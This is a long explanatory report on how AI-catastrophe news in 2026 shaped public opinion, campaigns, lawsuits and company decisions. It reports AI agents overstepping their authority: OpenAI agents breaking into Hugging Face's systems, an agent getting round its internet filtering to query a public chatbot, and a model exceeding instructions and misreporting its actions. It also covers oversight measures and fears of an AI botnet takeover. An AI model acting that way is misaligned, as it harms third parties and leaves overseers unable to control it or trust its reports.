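Americans' fear of an AI catastrophe changed little in 2026, but the subject became much more important to them that autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that the Democratic pollster David Shor found AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. The rise followed a run of news that began in July, when OpenAI lost control of some of its agents.

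### From the break-in to the resignation

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found that a large group of its AI agents had probably done it during a test.

Politicians and AI company staff reacted within two weeks. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports that President Trump floated further controls on AI development. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for "technical and governance tools" to "buy time" for dealing with new risks. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and senior figures at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Euronews covered the petition on 29 July in *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026).

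Coverage resumed on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part, and AFP put that number in its headline.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had worked for three years, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces much of the thread he posted on X. He wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had grasped them but believed they must win the race because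 nobody else would act responsibly. He was hopeful that companies could coordinate, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

The thread drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied the same day that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported both statements the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Leo Gao of OpenAI gave his own warning on 10 September, and Amodei and Sam Altman had followed by the 14th. Robert O'Callahan later left Google, where his team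 was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper.

Coxon qualified some of his claims in interviews. He told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction, because today's models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what the pressure to win would lead to. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of his experience was at OpenAI. Other interviews were more alarming than the thread. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told the Wall Street Journal that things "could be out of control already" by the end of 2027.

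### What politicians did

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he went to Washington to see one representative, and about six members of Congress came in to ask questions such as how much time was left.

Mowshowitz also describes a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, showed a slide about Hugging Face, and one senator asked whether Congress should outlaw recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who thought every senator there wanted new legislation and stricter liability for developers. The observer acknowledged that they were a small part of Congress, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried about it than their colleagues.

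California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued the company. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

Trump had suggested controls in July, but by the end of September he wanted AI companies to regulate themselves. His administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it commissioned a report on the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity and on the control of models, and asked the defence official Emil Michael to set up a way to report incidents. Hashim and Irwin also found that Leading the Future, the main political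 fund opposed to AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Donors may have stopped giving because of the news, though some had already given large sums.

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill announced it five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation could not have caused it. Representative Greg Casar had come to fear human extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The resignation more likely widened his audience than changed his mind.

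### Why a resignation becomes news

Some of what Hubinger wrote on 8 September repeated things Anthropic had already published, though few people read technical reports from AI companies. He noted that Anthropic's latest Risk Report described the risk from present models as low, and that the company had said self-improvement was happening faster than it expected.

To explain such differences, the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge argued in 1965 that an event is more likely to become news if it happens quickly, is surprising and easy to interpret, involves particular people, and is bad. A risk report describes slow changes in cautious language and rarely has a central character. Coxon's resignation happened on one day and set an employee against two rich companies, and he admitted that he had helped build the systems he feared. He also left two months before he would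 have received any of his shares in Anthropic, and giving up that money made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. Semafor reported this in the second paragraph of its article on Trump and the petition. The researchers defined a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a severe cyberattack might count as one even if it killed very few people.

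Coxon's resignation made a simpler story than that of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he left in February 2026. Sharma told colleagues that "the world is in peril", according to UnHerd (2026), but he was warning about a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Coxon directly accused two named companies, and he spoke after two months of stories about rogue agents, so editors could present his warning as the latest development. The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report, described his statement as one of a series of "increasingly dire warnings" from inside the industry.

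### Company staff as witnesses

Protesters quickly began to quote these insiders. Irreplaceable put seven quotations on the page for its October walkout under the words "In their own words". Five came from current or former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, and two came from senators. All seven dated from the first two weeks of September. Quoting insiders helps protesters answer the objection that they do not understand the technology.

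The page leaves out some of what the insiders said. It quotes Hubinger's estimate but omits his views that Anthropic is trying its best and that present models pose little risk. It quotes Altman saying that AI progress could go very badly in two ways but includes only one, losing control of the future to AI. Readers could conclude that Hubinger was afraid of the current version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, although the cuts do not reverse anyone's meaning.

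Campaigners also took Hubinger's estimate to Downing Street in mid-September, where they demanded stronger safeguards. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) called the estimate a warning from "scientists". Other researchers have given similar or higher figures, but Hubinger's was a personal judgement. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk.

Hubinger's deadline is also easy to confuse with Coxon's. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which IBTimes Australia's headline turned into 2030, whereas Hubinger meant the next ten years. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over those ten years, only about four percentage points of it would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may expect the danger to come early, but his figure covers only the ten years as a whole.

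In November, Irreplaceable's education fund and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company in San Francisco to freeze the development of increasingly advanced models, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs allege that the companies' own executives have warned of imminent and catastrophic risks. One of the plaintiffs, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban in September.

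A warning can help show that a company knew about a danger, but it does not prove that a particular model is dangerous. The companies can also reply with statements like Hubinger's about current models. The lawsuit could make insiders less useful as witnesses, because it gives company lawyers a stronger reason to tell staff to keep quiet.

### What happened to PauseAI's recruits

The rise in PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups is the clearest evidence that the news helped a campaign. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva republished. That peak was nearly 14 times the rate of about 50 a week before the attack.

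The article also mentions a fourfold increase during August and September, which is compatible with the weekly figures. At 50 sign-ups a week, PauseAI would have expected about 440 in those two months. Four times that is about 1,750, and subtracting the 681 leaves roughly 140 for each of the other weeks.

In 2025, after two years of work, PauseAI had just over 600 members. More people than that signed up in a single week, although filling in a form takes much less commitment than going to meetings. srednja.hr, which credits the Guardian, wrote that the number of volunteers had risen to 681, which makes one week's sign-ups sound like the organisation's total.

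We can't attribute all of that week's recruitment to Coxon's warning. Hubinger and Gao gave their warnings in the same few days, and PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that could have brought in recruits themselves. People may also respond to several stories together. Emma, the bartender who filmed Pull the Plug's protest against Nvidia, joined the group after growing more alarmed over the summer, first by the Hugging Face attack and then by Coxon's warning.

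PauseAI received only one sign-up for about every 184,000 views of Coxon's thread. Many of those views were repeats, and most readers had probably never heard of PauseAI. Coxon had addressed his final appeal to AI researchers and did not ask the public to join anything.

The figures may also leave out many Americans, because they may not include people who joined PauseAI US. That group and PauseAI Global had recently "split acrimoniously", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, and srednja.hr attributes the sign-ups to the global body.

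PauseAI does not seem to have published a later figure for how many recruits stayed. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, said that many volunteers had decided to give much more of their time, but he spoke only a few weeks after the peak. If one in ten of the 681 were still active by Christmas, that would be 68 people, or four for each of the 17 countries where PauseAI has a group.

Keeping recruits takes staff. A half-hour conversation with each of the 681 would take 340 hours, more than eight people could manage in a working week. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that campaign groups like these have far too little money compared with the rest of the AI safety field and need more within weeks, not months. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control, and so knows the work firsthand but also has an interest in seeing it funded.

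Attendance at protests did not rise as sharply as sign-ups. The San Francisco march on 17 September, nine days after Coxon's thread, drew only dozens of people. PauseAI UK's march in November drew hundreds, but it is unclear whether that was more than in February. MIRI has tried to avoid an embarrassing turnout by using an assurance contract, under which it will hold a march on Washington only if 100,000 people sign up.

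Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity that opposes some of the country's 21 or more planned data centres, said its supporter list had grown from 400 to 4,000.

### What research on news coverage can explain

Studies of earlier AI coverage found that companies heavily influenced it. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen examined 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements and similar initiatives. A third of the people and organisations cited in the articles came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and about six times as many as from government.

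Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied 30 years of New York Times coverage of AI for *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, with growing hopes for health care and education. Fears of losing control of AI and of losing jobs also became more common in the later years. The study predates ChatGPT and the 2023 pause letter, so it can't show how often the news mentions extinction now.

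Reporters in September 2026 still relied on company staff, but as critics of the companies. A researcher who only counted sources would put Coxon and an OpenAI press officer in much the same category. A count for 2026 would need to record whether each source defended or accused a company, and whether the danger they described was present or future.

Experiments show that news coverage can influence which problems people consider important, an effect called agenda-setting. For a study published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder asked residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch television news for a week. They had secretly edited the programmes to include more stories about a particular problem, such as weaknesses in American defence. Viewers generally rated that problem as more important afterwards than before. It is therefore plausible that news coverage caused much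 of the rise Shor measured.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, as ethics campaigners complained in 2023. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present effects on society or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms. All groups were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction.

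Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK handed out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London that autumn. He called it the easiest leafleting the group had ever done, because people kept coming up to talk. They mostly wanted to discuss schoolchildren losing the ability to think and AI producing sloppy work in offices. Young people were more likely to mention AI "killing everyone".

Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the claim that extinction stories distract readers, but they do not show whether those stories displace others. Editors have limited space, and participants in an experiment never see the articles an editor left out. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories about AI a week, eight on present harms. After a resignation like Coxon's, it might run six on extinction and four on present harms. Its readers could be just as angry about unfair hiring software as before, but they would be less likely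 to learn of a new case. Politicians' time is also limited, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents takes hours that senators could have spent on AI in hiring.

The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. In September, people saw the same warning for days, often from friends, along with replies from executives and politicians. They could also ignore it, which is harder to do in an experiment. Repetition might strengthen the effects, or people might get bored.

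The effect of a real news cycle is hard to study because the news reaches almost everyone at once, leaving no comparison group. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people from 5 to 11 September could have compared answers from before and after Coxon's resignation. If the people interviewed on different days were otherwise alike, a sudden jump on 8 September would be good evidence of an immediate effect. The comparison would be less useful for measuring lasting change, because Amodei's call for a slowdown came four days later.

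### Hype, alarm and real incidents

Some critics think warnings like these do harm even when they are sincere. Nirit Weiss-Blatt's concern about violence, which she raised with Fortune (2026) in April, applies to news stories as well as campaigners' speeches. Other critics suspect that the companies use the warnings to advertise their products, because a product that could end the world sounds impressive, or to get regulations that would keep out smaller rivals.

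Mowshowitz replies that if companies were using such warnings as marketing, they would not discourage employees from repeating them. He points to interviews about existential risk that Palisade Research, a non-profit, conducted with current and former laboratory staff. Former employees usually speak more freely, which he says is because current employees face pressure from colleagues and sometimes lack permission to speak, especially at Anthropic. The argument is reasonable, but Hubinger and Gao both spoke bluntly in September while still employed, so the pressure did not silence everyone. The most worried employees are also the most likely to leave and give interviews, and they may not represent the rest.

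Coxon's lost shares and the July attack are stronger evidence against the charge of marketing. In the attack, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and outside researchers examined what the agents had done. The attack was a crime against another business and led to a subpoena from California's attorney general, so it is unlikely to have been the start of an advertising campaign.

The attack shows that agents can act together against their developer's wishes and cause real damage, which makes loss of control easier to imagine, but it does not show that AI will kill everyone. Coxon's prediction depends on future systems becoming much more capable before anyone learns to control them. Reporters can avoid hype and false reassurance by making clear which claims concern today's models. Hubinger, Coxon and Anthropic's own report all made that distinction, but it was easy to lose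 in a headline.

Around the start of October, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies warn investors of possible dangers partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the statement shows that Anthropic thought the risk worth disclosing, but not how likely it thought the risk was.

### Paid creators

Campaigners can reach people through creators with large followings on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram, as well as through journalists. Safety groups have paid for some of this work, as the Future of Life Institute does through its digital media accelerator. Irreplaceable wanted its paid organisers to work with creators, but it is unclear from Protos's summary of the job description whether the creators would be paid too.

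Team Human, a campaign for a global slowdown through international agreements, probably has the largest audience of these efforts. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* names the science channel Kurzgesagt and the engineer Mark Rober among the campaign's leaders, and claims that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers. There is no evidence that Team Human pays them. The campaign is more open than Irreplaceable about its link with the Center for AI Safety, which it says will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

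The 300 million figure is a total of subscriptions, so someone who subscribes to both Kurzgesagt and Mark Rober probably counts twice. Subscribers to a science channel also do not necessarily agree with its owner about AI treaties. Creators may still persuade people whom PauseAI would not reach, because viewers already know and trust them.

Technology companies also pay creators to promote AI products. This is ordinary advertising, but it too can influence what viewers think of AI. American consumer rules require creators to disclose paid product endorsements, but federal election rules generally do not require them to disclose payment for political posts. Viewers may therefore learn that a company sponsored a video praising its chatbot, but not that a campaign paid for a video calling for a freeze or one opposing regulation.

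## What public pressure changed in AI safety work

While campaign groups were gaining recruits in the summer and autumn of 2026, the AI companies and the White House were changing course. Protesters had been asking for slower development and outside checks, so they could claim some credit. But the companies also had to deal with worried staff, a growing number of lawsuits and investigations, and agents that had broken into other firms' systems.

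| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,200 AI company employees ask the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI | Automated AI research could outrun human control |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed training | The Hugging Face attack and the hacking ability of its Astra model |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises permanent outside evaluators, and OpenAI follows | AI is speeding up its own development; the Hugging Face attack |
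| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | An agent got round its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions |
| 29 September | Six companies and President Trump sign a voluntary accord | Safety, and trust among "customers and the public" |

Protest is not among these reasons. That counts only slightly against protest as a cause, because few executives would credit protesters who chain their office doors shut. Suppose the initial estimate is a 30% chance that protest mattered. If executives would mention it 20% of the time when it had mattered and 2% of the time when it hadn't, their silence lowers that estimate to about 26%. The timing of each decision and what the company was already planning are better evidence.

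### The employees' letter

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this distinction got the letter many of its signatures, because people who thought a slowdown was premature could still sign.

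Mowshowitz quotes a count of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the people who listed those companies as their employer on LinkedIn. Most staff therefore did not sign, but some very senior people did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Dario Amodei also signed, so at Anthropic the letter expressed management's view as much as it pressured management.

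The letter came out a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It focuses on AI that automates AI research, which Anthropic had published work on in June, and does not mention the attack. The attack probably made more people willing to sign. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote that "recent events" had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought.

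The letter also came 17 days after the July march in San Francisco, but none of the signatories whom Mowshowitz quotes mentions protesters. Some explicitly rejected a halt. The same OpenAI employee called the letter the first of its kind to seem "meaningfully reasonable" and added, "I'm not in favor of stopping." Stop AI's blockades may have made a request for preparation look moderate, as research on radical flanks would predict, but nobody has tested this among AI company staff.

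### Amodei's essay and the outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said two things had convinced him to call for a slowdown. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

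He did not present this as a concession to earlier campaigners. He wrote that a pause "made little sense back then", in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them in the extra time. He defines pacing as companies taking enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He did not offer the conditional pause that Stop the AI Race had requested.

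Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access to check whether it followed its own safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei also wants tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States.

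Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, an idea that was already circulating. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had called for rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that frontier developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Some form of outside evaluation was therefore likely by the autumn even without the marches. In September, Anthropic went further by promising to act before any law required it to and by offering evaluators permanent access.

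Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, four days before Amodei's essay, may have influenced the essay's timing. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation had made safety concerns mainstream, so Amodei could expect a good reception. The resignation is less likely to have given him the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and said that pacing had been a primary topic at his company "in recent weeks".

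Commercial interests could also explain why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning at the time and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that binds everybody, and investors may like a company that appears responsible. Karpf thinks the industry should not police itself, so his objection holds even if Amodei is sincere.

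OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements give them less access than employees have. It also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Altman made that pledge publicly and without conditions, so outsiders can at least hold him to it.

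### Anthropic's pace after the call for a slowdown

METR has also examined how fast Anthropic is improving its models, with access to the company's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR concluded that by October the rate of improvement was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

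These figures are uncertain. The benchmark index behind them measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants a slower race, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for the result.

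The report covers only the first weeks after Amodei's essay, so it cannot show whether Anthropic will slow down later. It does show that Anthropic was rapidly accelerating development while a call for restraint came from inside the company. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the review began well before the promise of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. Anthropic had arranged the review earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate. The review was the most thorough outside inspection of the autumn, and it therefore owed little to the September news and probably little to protest.

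### OpenAI's pauses and its cancelled release

The incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Axios reported that Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said by the end of July that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The employees' letter appeared in the same week, too late to have been the main cause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave a second reason. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI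 Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was pressing ahead.

A company's own rules can make it slow down without pressure from protesters, but OpenAI's rules did not stop it from releasing the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later with additional safeguards.

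The pause in late September had an even more direct cause. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet used a gap in the filtering of its network requests to question a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the training run did not stop automatically, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed a fix and tested the system further. It permanently abandoned the model involved in the incident.

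Several explanations fit the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra equally well. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers would not want an agent with these faults, so OpenAI had both a business reason and a safety reason to hold it back.

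OpenAI also had legal reasons to shelve the model. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. A Senate subcommittee was due to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week. Releasing a model that misled its users would have given both the attorney general and the subcommittee new evidence. OpenAI has not said how much the lawsuit or the hearing influenced it, and nobody can separate its motives without the company's internal records.

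Staff pressure does not seem to have been enough before the summer. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, it took the incidents to make those warnings persuasive.

Public scrutiny may have had more influence on what OpenAI disclosed. The company could have paused its training in September without telling anyone about the agent and the chatbot. Its detailed public account reassured regulators and customers but also gave campaigners another story. Lawsuits, the press and protesters all make it more damaging for a company to be caught hiding an incident, and OpenAI's decision to publish could reflect any or all of these pressures.

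### The White House accord

President Trump had little interest in restricting AI before the summer. In May he cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on frontier models because he disliked part of the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised order for voluntary cooperation in June, without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026).

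The signatories of the 29 September accord promised more. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on each model, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The signatories also accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws" later. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the agreement in court. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

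Public concern could explain why Trump held the event. He signed five weeks before the midterm elections, when polls showed that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. An accord let him respond to that concern without a new law. The companies had their own reason to sign, since a voluntary agreement might persuade Congress that regulation was unnecessary. But the summer's incidents had helped bring the subject to the attention of both the president and the public, so it is hard to treat public concern as a separate cause. The influence of protest is even harder to establish, because far more people told pollsters that AI was developing too fast than had ever been to a march.

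Even if public pressure helped produce the accord, it did not change Trump's view of a slowdown. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at the signing, and he vowed the same day not to "stifle" AI. The two sides also interpreted the accord differently. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", as Basu reports.

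Calls for a slowdown also met opposition in China. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. Amodei's demand for tighter chip controls made that accusation easy to make. The demand also makes the treaty that protesters want harder to negotiate, although the protesters have asked both countries to accept the same limits.

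### Communicators, treaties and verification

The incidents also changed daily safety work inside OpenAI. After the September escape, the company added two independent layers of blocking, either of which would have stopped the agent. It had already expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and promised more alignment research. Each measure followed a specific failure or test result, so these changes have the clearest causes.

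It is harder to tell whether the wider field has shifted towards public communication. On 27 August the founder of an AI safety fellowship introduced 14 new "AI Safety Communicators", according to Protos. This was before Coxon resigned on 8 September, so the fellowship was not reacting to the attention that followed. The announcement shows that someone thought the field needed communicators, but not whether any of the 14 gave up research to do the work or have since changed anyone's mind.

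Other work on public opinion and treaties is older still. The AI Policy Institute commissioned its first polls in 2023. In January 2024, when PauseAI was less than a year old, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of its alignment research. It made this change because it had come to think the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its draft treaty of May 2026 came out of that decision.

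Work on verification got a clearer push in 2026. The think tank IFP used the employees' letter as the starting point for a policy report with at least 23 recommendations. One is that the United States should use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Another is that national AI institutes should build the technical capacity to verify one. These are still proposals, and the research needs funding and people to do it.

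A shift toward communication would show up in its share of money and staff. For example, if funders raised their spending on communication from $10 million to $20 million a year while their total spending on AI safety rose from $100 million to $250 million, communication spending would double but its share would fall from 10% to 8%. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for 2026. Coefficient Giving's largest announcement in this area that year, its funding for Kairos, was for student groups and research training.

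The best evidence on whether public pressure brought more people into AI safety research is that applications to SPAR, Kairos's research programme, more than doubled in six months. Joseph Miller and Michaël Trazzi moved from research into campaigning, but both did so before the summer of 2026.

### Safety researchers' dispute over protest

In *The Case for AI Advocacy to the Public* (2023), Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, argued that people worried about AI had relied too heavily on private influence over companies and governments and had neglected the public. Maxime Fournes and David Krueger, who both have technical backgrounds in AI, have since turned to public campaigning too. They hope politicians and executives who want to act will find it easier when voters demand it.

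Some company researchers agree with part of this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, wrote that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI and that voters need much more information from the companies to do so. But people who want preparation for a slowdown often distance themselves from people who want a halt. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who supported the letter, said, "I don't think anyone wants to stop AI now." The group Stop AI does want to stop it, and several hundred people had marched past OpenAI's offices that month.

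Later events only partly support Elmore's claim. In Britain, Andy Burnham promised to seek an international compact on AI safety after years of campaigning in Parliament, though he cited official briefings and talks with company heads. Trump refused to slow development even though the public was worried and the heads of several AI companies were asking for government help. Public demand makes it easier for leaders to act, but they still have to want to. AI also remained a low priority for American voters, so Trump may have seen little political risk in refusing.

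Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made an early version of the critics' case in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that alignment researchers learn by testing the most capable models, so a pause would give them less to learn from, and that a pause in only some countries would move the work to less careful ones. Amodei's essay contains a partial answer to her first point. He wrote that today's models are a "gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and that another year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. Her second point still applies to any national freeze.

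Researchers can also lose another kind of access, because they need a company's permission to see unreleased models and internal data. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and an evaluator that joined a blockade might not be invited back. So far, access has grown across the field as a whole. METR and three other assessors gained more access to OpenAI in November, after the year's largest protests. But they had stayed out of those protests, so this is little evidence of how a company would treat researchers who took part.

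Mowshowitz has held a view close to both camps. Before the Hugging Face attack, he opposed forcing companies to slow down because he thought the available tools were poor and the time was not right. Three years of pause campaigns had not changed his mind, but the attack did, and he then wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to stop and solve its alignment problems.

His worry about poor policy tools has some support. The Sanders–Casar bill could stop a company from fixing a model it has already released, and the power caps in many towns would still allow a very large training run. Campaigners can reply that most first drafts have faults and that the companies had three years to suggest better rules.

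Mowshowitz and Nate Soares of MIRI also disagree over how plainly to describe the danger. Soares called the employees' letter decent "by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the risk of extinction. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, officials would close it, and nobody would begin by praising its benefits for commuters. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language but believes many signatories would have refused it. The public might have learned more from Soares's wording, but a letter with a few dozen names would have been weaker evidence to politicians of opinion inside the companies.

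People who want both parties to support AI regulation often fear that the issue will become partisan. The parties' voters seemed further apart on the pace of AI in September than in June, though different pollsters asked the questions. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and Amodei has never joined a protest, so hostility on the right does not depend on marches. That hostility is not universal, since Senator Josh Hawley, a conservative, has taken up the subject, and opposition to data centres is strong among Republicans.

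Anton Leicht's objection that a movement's founders cannot control where it goes has held up best. Irreplaceable asked for a freeze on frontier development, but some of its own organisers asked for a freeze on data centres. In November, voters approved limits on data centres in about 40 communities, while both bills to pause AI training were still in committee. The most visible harm has so far led to most of the rules. But extinction might not have received more attention if data centres had received less. Many of those voters were angry about their electricity bills before any safety campaigner spoke to them, and experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi suggest that people can worry about both dangers at once.
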